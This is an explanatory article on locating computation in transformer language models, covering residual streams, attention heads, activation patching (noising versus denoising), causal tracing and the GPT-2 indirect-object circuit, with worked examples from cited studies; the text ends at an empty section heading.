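# Locating computation in transformer models with activation patching and attention entropy

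## What happens inside a transformer, and what it means to locate a computation

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of inputs, such as the words of a text, into a prediction by passing them through a stack of similar layers. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Training sets the numbers inside them, often many billions, and nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to answer a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. One of their basic tasks is localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that do a given piece of work, such as recalling that the Colosseum is in Rome.

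Researchers try to locate a computation by intervening on the model or by observing it. Interventions include activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, and ablation, which removes a part of the model. In both cases, the researcher checks how the output changes. Observational methods include computing attention entropy, which measures how widely a part of the network spreads its attention over the text. The value of either kind of evidence depends on how the model's parts interact.

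### From a prompt to a prediction

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a translation model. One stack of layers (the encoder) processed the source sentence, and another (the decoder) produced the translation. Most language models keep only the decoder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Given the text so far, a decoder assigns a score to every possible next token.

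*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we can treat each of the four words as one token. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This turns the prompt into four vectors, each of which has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The original transformer also added a signal for word order to these vectors, but many newer models encode position during the attention step instead.

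From here on, every layer adds to these vectors and never replaces them. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. A layer has an attention part and a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and it performs two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only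 channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

The two additions do different work. At the start, the vector for "in" contains nothing about the Colosseum. Only attention can bring that information over, because only attention moves anything between positions. The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, passes each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

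$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron, and $w_u$ is that neuron's row of $W_{\text{out}}$. The neurons are often described as a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector to the degree that the pattern is present. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts this description from earlier work.

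After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "in", by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the total to give probabilities, and the probability of "Rome" should be high. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often track a logit difference, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

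Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding. These terms give each component's exact share of the logit only if one treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as a constant. More seriously, they leave out the effect a component has through later components, which in a deep model may be most of its effect.

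### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads running side by side; the original transformer had eight per layer. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices to get a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers (call the length $d_h$). For the reading position $i$ the head then computes

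$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\,v_j$$

The weights $a_{i,j}$ are the head's attention pattern. For each reading position, they sum to 1 and cover only that position and the ones before it, since a decoder masks out later text. Suppose that at "in" the scores for "The", "Colosseum", "is" and "in" are 0, 3, 0 and 0 (invented numbers). The softmax gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.87 and each of the others about 0.04, so $z_i$ is mostly the value vector of "Colosseum". A last matrix, $W_O^h$, turns $z_i$ into a vector of the residual stream's full length, which the model adds to the stream at "in".

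Substituting the definitions shows that the head falls into two parts:

$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \frac{x_i\,(W_QW_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\;x_j\,(W_VW_O^h)$$

The query-key part, $W_QW_K^{\top}$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output part, $W_VW_O^h$, determines what it writes when it attends to them. The two parts share no parameters, so heads with identical attention patterns can write entirely different things. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the value-output parts do all the remaining computation.

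Tracing only one of these parts can leave the main question unanswered. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their earlier method traced only the value-output side. It correctly showed that the model said "Sally" because heads had copied from the token "Sally", but it didn't explain why those heads attended to that token. On the query-key side, they found that the heads' scores depended on a match with names in general and with names of aunts and uncles specifically. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from only the keys of the heads involved, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

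In the original design the heads do not each come with a separate $W_O^h$. The model joins the vectors $z^1, \dots, z^H$ of a layer's $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output projection, $W_O$. Cutting $W_O$ into blocks of rows, one block per head, shows that the two descriptions agree:

$$[\,z^1\; z^2 \cdots z^H\,]\;W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z^h W_O^h$$

Before $W_O$ is applied, each head has its own slice of the joined vector, so a researcher can intervene on a single head by overwriting only its slice. Multiplying by $W_O$ adds the heads' contributions together, and a researcher can't separate them using the sum alone.

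### Depth as an order in time

Layers run in sequence. Layer 10 works on what layers 1 to 9 have left in the residual stream, and nothing from layer 20 can reach it within the same forward pass (one run from tokens to logits). Likewise, a head in layer 10 that reads from an earlier word gets that word's vector as it stood after layer 9. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only through the token the model emits. "Earlier" can therefore refer to a position in the text or to a lower layer, which runs first.

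This order can cause the model to fail to answer a question. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six open models queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon, and the answer is his spouse, Yoko Ono. They used a technique called Patchscopes to find when each name became readable, copying vectors from successive layers into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity each vector encodes. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first became readable at about layer 8 on average, at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono at about layer 17, at the end of the prompt.

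They then tested queries that a model got wrong although it could answer each half alone. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the run continue from there. For 32% to 66% of these failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Choosing the best pair of layers after the fact inflates that figure, but the result fits the explanation that the first step finished too late, at a depth where the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second.

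### Present, used, computed

The question "Where does the model handle this?" can mean where information is present, used, or computed. Information is *present* at a layer and position if it can be recovered from the vector there. It is *used* there if later components read it from that vector and this affects the output. It is *computed* by the component that first produces it from other information.

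Heimersheim and Nanda invented a tiny circuit that shows the difference between where information is present, where it is computed and where it is used. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the second layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Ten idle layers follow. "Nobel" stays present at the "Peace" position from the first layer to the last because nothing erases it, but only the neuron in layer 2 uses it there. No component computes it, since it came with the input. "Prize" is computed in layer 2, present in every later layer, and used only at the end, by the unembedding. Someone who examined layer 8 would find both words and could easily conclude, wrongly, that layer 8 computed or used them.

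Real networks show the same split. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. A model of this kind processes pieces of the image instead of words, and its answer is computed from the vector at one extra position, the CLS token. They tested whether the count was present at a position with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the count from that position's vector. They then patched vectors between images with different counts to test whether the model used that information.

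In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the count more than 90% of the time, yet replacing that patch's vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on those patches, but moving a patch's vector from a two-shape image to the matching place in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing into it until then. These results come from one small model trained on synthetic pictures, so they are weak evidence of how common such mismatches are, but they show that a probe can be accurate where the model doesn't use the information and inaccurate where it does.

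The order in which results become readable is no more reliable as a guide to the order of computation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the Lennon-and-Ono kind of test to chains of up to four facts. With two facts, the intermediate name still became readable first. With four facts in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt from about layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate name, which became readable at the subject of the question between layers 5 and 6. They conclude that the model recalls facts broadly and in parallel, then selects among them, instead of recalling them one at a time. Part of the effect may come from the method, because Patchscopes passes the copied vector through further layers of the model, and those layers could finish a computation that the original run had only begun.

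### Observing and intervening

Probes, attention maps and attention entropy are all observational methods, in which the researcher records an ordinary run and looks for regularities. One weakness is that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for part of speech that detects word frequency instead.

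Even a more accurate probe would not show whether the layer it reads causes the model's behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a researcher who finds that a layer's activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both this layer and the refusal. The data would look the same either way. Such common causes are close to the norm in transformers, because the residual stream carries the early layers' outputs past all the later layers.

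An intervention tests whether an activation $h$ affects the output. The researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, lets the rest of the run proceed, and compares the output with that of the unedited run. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher is studying $p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ instead of $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$. Earlier layers no longer determine $h$, so if the output changes, the edit to $h$ must have caused it. This kind of experiment is easier here than in most sciences, because researchers can edit any activation in the network and rerun the same input with everything else upstream unchanged.

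*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge in a language model. The researchers took a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split those activations into thousands of learned directions, or features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank, with shared features flipping 12% and probe-only features 8.5%, so the largest gap in the first results is probably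 an overestimate. The ordering still held, and the researchers could not have found it from the probe's weights alone.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention supports only the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a stronger reading of a patching result: that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel route, and that the output measurement reflects the property the researcher cares about.

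## Activation patching: moving an activation from one run to another

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from the same model's run on a different input. A researcher could instead set the activation to zero or to random numbers, but the model may never have produced such values in training, and its behaviour on them can be hard to interpret. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as which landmark they mention, the copied activation introduces only the effects of that difference.

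### Origins

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the idea from a branch of causal inference that separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Their example, from Judea Pearl, is a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. To isolate the aspirin's effect, one would need to observe the same patient without the drug but with the aspirin they would have taken had they been given the drug. No trial can observe one patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run a network on two versions of a sentence and move an activation from one run to the other.

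Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of that rise passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave only that neuron the value it takes when the sentence contains "man". This intervention is an activation patch, and it measures what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect.

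They also patched the attention patterns of heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, ten well-chosen heads reproduced the effect of patching all 144, and the first six they selected were all in layers 4 and 5. This was early evidence that a behaviour can depend on a small part of a model. However, many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net total.

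*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same operation in a stricter test and calls it an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). The researcher copies the activation at that location from the second run into the first. If the suspicion is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither original run gave 12, and a patch that only damaged the network would be unlikely to produce it, so the test checks what the location encodes as well as whether it affects the output. The hypothesis passes only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs.

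In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of activation patching they called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. Both names are still in use, often for the same experiment.

### Three runs and a sweep

To apply the method to factual recall, take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

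1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. Everything downstream of the patch then recomputes.

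The researcher measures the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", in all three runs. Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, where the model prefers "Paris". If a patch raises it from −1 to 2, recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched logit difference of −2 gives a recovery of −0.25, which means the clean activation pushed the output further towards "Paris".

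A single patch tests one component, so researchers repeat the patched run for every component of interest and plot the recoveries as a map. Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs, or 2,160 if they patch each head separately at each position of a 15-token prompt. The recoveries need not add up to 1. For example, if one component only passes on what an earlier one wrote, patching either can give a recovery of 1.

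The map can show only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with which leader is named, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because the latter do the same thing in both runs. The results of a sweep therefore depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, as well as the choice of output measure.

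### Denoising and noising

The procedure above is denoising: clean activations go into the corrupted run, and the researcher looks for what restores the behaviour. Noising goes the other way. The model runs on the clean prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the corrupted run, and the question is how much of the behaviour breaks:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

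The component that scored 0.75 under denoising might score only 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 under noising, if noising it lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.8. These results are compatible because denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer when the rest of the run is corrupted, while noising tests whether it is necessary when the rest is clean. The two scores would be equal if every component added its own fixed amount to the logit difference. They differ when the effect of one component depends on the state of another.

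Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two small imaginary circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. All three are "on" in the clean run and "off" in the corrupted run. C turns on only if both A and B are on in the AND circuit, while either is enough in the OR circuit.

| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone, or B alone | No effect | Restores the output |
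| Denoise C | Restores the output | Restores the output |
| Noise A alone, or B alone | Breaks the output | No effect |
| Noise C | Breaks the output | Breaks the output |

In the AND circuit, denoising A leaves B off, so C stays off. Noising A switches C off at once. Noising one component at a time therefore finds all three parts, while denoising finds only C. In the OR circuit, denoising finds all three. Noising A there leaves B on, which keeps C on, so only noising C breaks the output. (Heimersheim and Nanda's text slips on this last point and says that denoising C restores the output, although the experiment it describes is noising.)

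*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any number of inputs and adds the ADDER, a circuit in which each input contributes its own share. Noising and denoising both find all the inputs of an ADDER. Noising also finds all the inputs of an AND but not all those of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. The analysis assumes that C feeds directly into the output.

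Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to miss part of any redundant circuit. Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising and a denoising search and comparing the connections each one keeps. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. The two searches must be equally strict, because otherwise some ADDER connections appear on only one list and get the wrong label. In the language models they tested, OR circuits mostly joined backup routes for the same function, and AND circuits often joined routes for different functions that the model needed together.

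### What a successful patch brings with it

The imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit from the previous section contains an AND, since its neuron activates only when it receives both "Peace" and the "Nobel" that the head copies to that position. Heimersheim and Nanda work out what patching would find if the corrupted prompts were random words. Noising identifies the whole circuit, which consists of both word embeddings, the head, and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel", but a random word still replaces "Peace", so the neuron does not activate.

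Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour even though the head's output in that run is still corrupted. The neuron's saved value comes from the clean run, so it already reflects the head's clean output and all other clean computation upstream. High recovery at a late component is therefore weak evidence that the component itself performed the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a set of activations that restores the behaviour as a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a cut through which all the relevant information passes. Noising is used to look for every component in the circuit.

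If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", denoising the head is enough to restore the clean behavior, because the AND's other input is already present.

### Levels of patching

Researchers can patch at several levels of detail. The coarsest option is to replace the residual stream at every position of a layer. They can also replace it at a single position, or replace the output of one layer's attention block or MLP. For finer detail, they can patch a single attention head or neuron.

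A residual-stream patch replaces the whole vector at a position. A patch on one component's output replaces only what that component adds. If a component writes $c_i$ at position $i$, the patch changes the stream there by

$$c_i^{\text{clean}} - c_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

and leaves the rest of the vector corrupted. Patches on single heads usually have much smaller effects for this reason, and a recovery of 0.2 from one head can be a notable result where 0.2 from a residual-stream patch would not be.

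Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones where the coarse ones have an effect. This saves runs, since a model has far more neurons than layers.

The meaning of "layer 7" also varies between papers. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, patches the residual stream at the start of each layer, so a patch at layer 7 leaves out what layer 7 writes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, patches it at the end. Jiang also warns that in the software for GPT-NeoX models, the last entry in the list of saved residual-stream vectors has already gone through the final normalisation. A researcher who copies that entry into the last layer's output mixes two different quantities and gets no error message.

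### Why a whole-layer patch always succeeds

Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer restores the clean output by construction. Write $X^l(x)$ for all the residual-stream vectors after layer $l$ when the model reads input $x$. Layer $l+1$ computes its result from these vectors alone, layer $l+2$ works from that result, and so on up to the unembedding. The logits are therefore a fixed function $G_l$ of the vectors at layer $l$:

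$$\text{logits}(x) = G_l\big(X^l(x)\big)$$

In the patched run, the researcher replaces $X^l(x_{\text{corrupted}})$ with $X^l(x_{\text{clean}})$, and the remaining layers do what they always do:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{patched}} = G_l\big(X^l(x_{\text{clean}})\big) = \text{logits}(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Recovery is exactly 1 at every layer. The derivation doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a network with random weights would give the same result. It assumes that later layers have no other source of information, so it fails, for example, for a decoder that also reads an encoder's output, unless the researcher patches that output too.

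*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. Recovery was about 100% at each of the model's 18 layers, which the paper calls "consistent with a highly distributed representation". The result is equally consistent with a model that does all its computation in layer 3 and carries the answer forward unchanged. The experiment is useful for checking that the patching code works, and the paper's experiments on single heads don't depend on it.

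A patch at one position can locate something, because all the other positions stay corrupted. It restores the answer only if the relevant information sits at that position at that depth and the later layers still read it from there. Some of the results are known in advance:

- Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the altered token. Patching there amounts to typing in the clean prompt, so recovery is 1.
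- After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, so recovery there is again 1.
- In a decoder, positions before the altered token have identical vectors in both runs, so patching them changes nothing.

The informative part of the map is between these fixed points. It shows the layers where recovery falls at the altered token and the positions where it rises next.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares narrow and wide patches in a model that has to connect names with descriptions. The corrupted prompts had the names swapped. Patching only the name positions gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. The drop follows layers 13 to 16, where another group of tokens, the markers, reads the names. After that, the names may still be present at their own positions, but correcting them there comes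 too late. When the patch covered names, markers and descriptions together, recovery was at least 0.86 at every layer. This nearly flat result is close to that of patching the whole layer, and is about as uninformative about where the computation happens.

### Choosing a source run that separates two explanations

Patching one position shows where some difference between the prompts is located, but that difference may have several parts. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-3-4B the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Patching the position of the new number flipped the answer most often at layers 14 and 15 (83% and 75% of cases), and by layer 20 it no longer flipped the answer at all. At the last position of the prompt, patches at layers 21 and 22 flipped nearly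 every answer. Information had moved from the number to the end of the prompt, but it could have been either the outcome of the test (greater than 5 or not) or the finished answer word.

To find out whether the activations carry the answer word or the outcome of the test, they copied activations from a prompt with the rule swapped, so that numbers above 5 gave "cat" and all others "dog". Suppose the number in that prompt is 3, so the test is false and the answer is "dog". The prompt that receives the patch has the original rule and the number 8, so its answer is also "dog". If the patch carries the answer word, the output stays "dog". If it carries the outcome of the test, the output changes to "cat", which neither run would produce on its own, because the original rule gives "cat" when the test is false.

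At layers 20 to 22, the output changed to "cat" in 97% to 100% of cases. From layer 23 on, it stayed "dog". So the last position held the outcome of the test at layers 20 to 22, and the answer word from layer 23 on. The design uses the same logic as the 12 in the addition example, and it gives far better evidence about what an activation contains than high recovery alone.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

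Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

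Individual sentences vary a good deal around that average. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used in this research, includes "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to". "Dan" leads by only 1.72 in this example, but "Sid" leads by 5.28 when Dan is the giver.

A built-in preference for one name skews the recovery score. With the first sentence as the clean prompt, the logit of "Dan" minus that of "Sid" rises from −5.28 in the corrupted run to 1.72 in the clean run, a gap of 7. A patch that only brought this difference to 0, making the two names equally likely, would score a recovery of 0.75. With the prompts exchanged, the same result would score 0.25. Nanda recommends using each pair in both directions and averaging, which cancels such preferences.

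Nanda patched the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, using prompts that differed only in who gave the bag. In the early layers, patching restored the right answer only at the second name, where the prompts differ. In layers 7 and 8, the effect shifted to the final "to", where it stayed in later layers. Patching the words in between, such as "gave" and "bag", did not restore the answer.

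The shift shows when the information moves but not how the model uses it, because different computations can produce the same map. As Nanda points out, the model might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that fact to the end, or it might send the name "John" itself and only then compare it with the earlier names.

Wang and colleagues used finer interventions to find out, chiefly path patching, which limits a patch to its effect on chosen later components. They worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Five of these carry out the procedure in an ordinary run:

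| Class | Works at | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | The first "John" | The fact that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | The fact that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | "went" | The same two facts, by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
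| Name mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary", which raises its logit |

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when a researcher removes the regular ones.

The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the effect moves on Nanda's map. They write into the queries of the name movers, which changes where those heads attend. When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with one from sentences containing three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

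A further experiment tested whether the signal contains the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. It used sentences in which the name and position information conflicted, and patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from those sentences. Changing the position information lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These early heads therefore pass on a pointer to the repeated name's position, and the model detects the repetition at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads also pass on some information about the name itself, but it matters less than the position.

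Patching heads one at a time finds only part of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", denoised each head in turn, and flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they flagged was in the circuit, but they found only three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers, and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. This may be partly because the three name movers divide the copying between them, so patching one has little effect, while a single S-inhibition head can influence all three.

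## How the corrupted input and the metric change the answer

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so researchers can look for different parts of a model by changing the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the Colosseum. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the text, but can miss the parts that recall the location, because both prompts may use them in the same way. Patching with "The Louvre is in" instead finds the parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but one calls for its city and the other for its country, patching finds the parts that select which fact to recall.

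### Small changes to the corrupted prompt

Much smaller changes matter too. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of corruptions for the indirect object task, with "Mary and John … John" as the clean prompt and "Mary" as the right answer.

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The answer is the other name, in the other place | The answer's name and position |
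| "John and Mary … Mary" | The answer is the other name, in the same place | The answer's name only |
| "Mary and John … Alice" | No name repeats | The detection of a repeated name |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | All names change and none repeats | All the relevant components |

Zhang and Nanda found that such choices change which heads a sweep detects. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they missed two of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and kept the second "John", they found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads. This is probably because the new corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can correct where the name movers attend, but they still have no "Mary" to copy, whereas restoring a name mover's output supplies the name directly.

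The same site can look decisive or irrelevant depending on the source prompt. When Thavarasa and Sukumar studied the "dog" or "cat" rule, patches at layers 21 and 22 flipped nearly every answer if the source prompt had a different test outcome. Patches at the same layers flipped no answers when the source prompt had a number above 5 and a swapped rule, which changed the answer to "cat" but left the test outcome the same.

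*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions, using one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the symbol of the right option and another that changes its content. It notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing the prompt as little as possible, which narrows down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

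### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoided the need for a second prompt by adding noise to the first. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their version of the three runs is called causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researcher saves its activations.
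2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same words, but the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one activation back to its clean value and lets everything downstream recompute.

They measured the probability $P$ of the right answer, "Seattle", in each run:

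$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The drop can be far larger for individual facts. In a Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.

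Restoring the residual stream worked well at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the single vector at that token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

Meng and colleagues separated the MLPs from attention by restoring the outputs of one or the other instead of the whole vector. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLPs raised the probability by 6.6 points and the best window of attention outputs by only 1.6. They also found that restoring an early residual-stream vector lost its effect when they held the later MLPs at that token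 at their corrupted values, while restoring a vector from a higher layer still worked. They saw no such contrast between early and higher layers when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. This is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the windows alone, because it shows that the early vectors act through the MLPs.

From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one such MLP. In the example about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, however, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token of the subject.

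### Noise against token replacement

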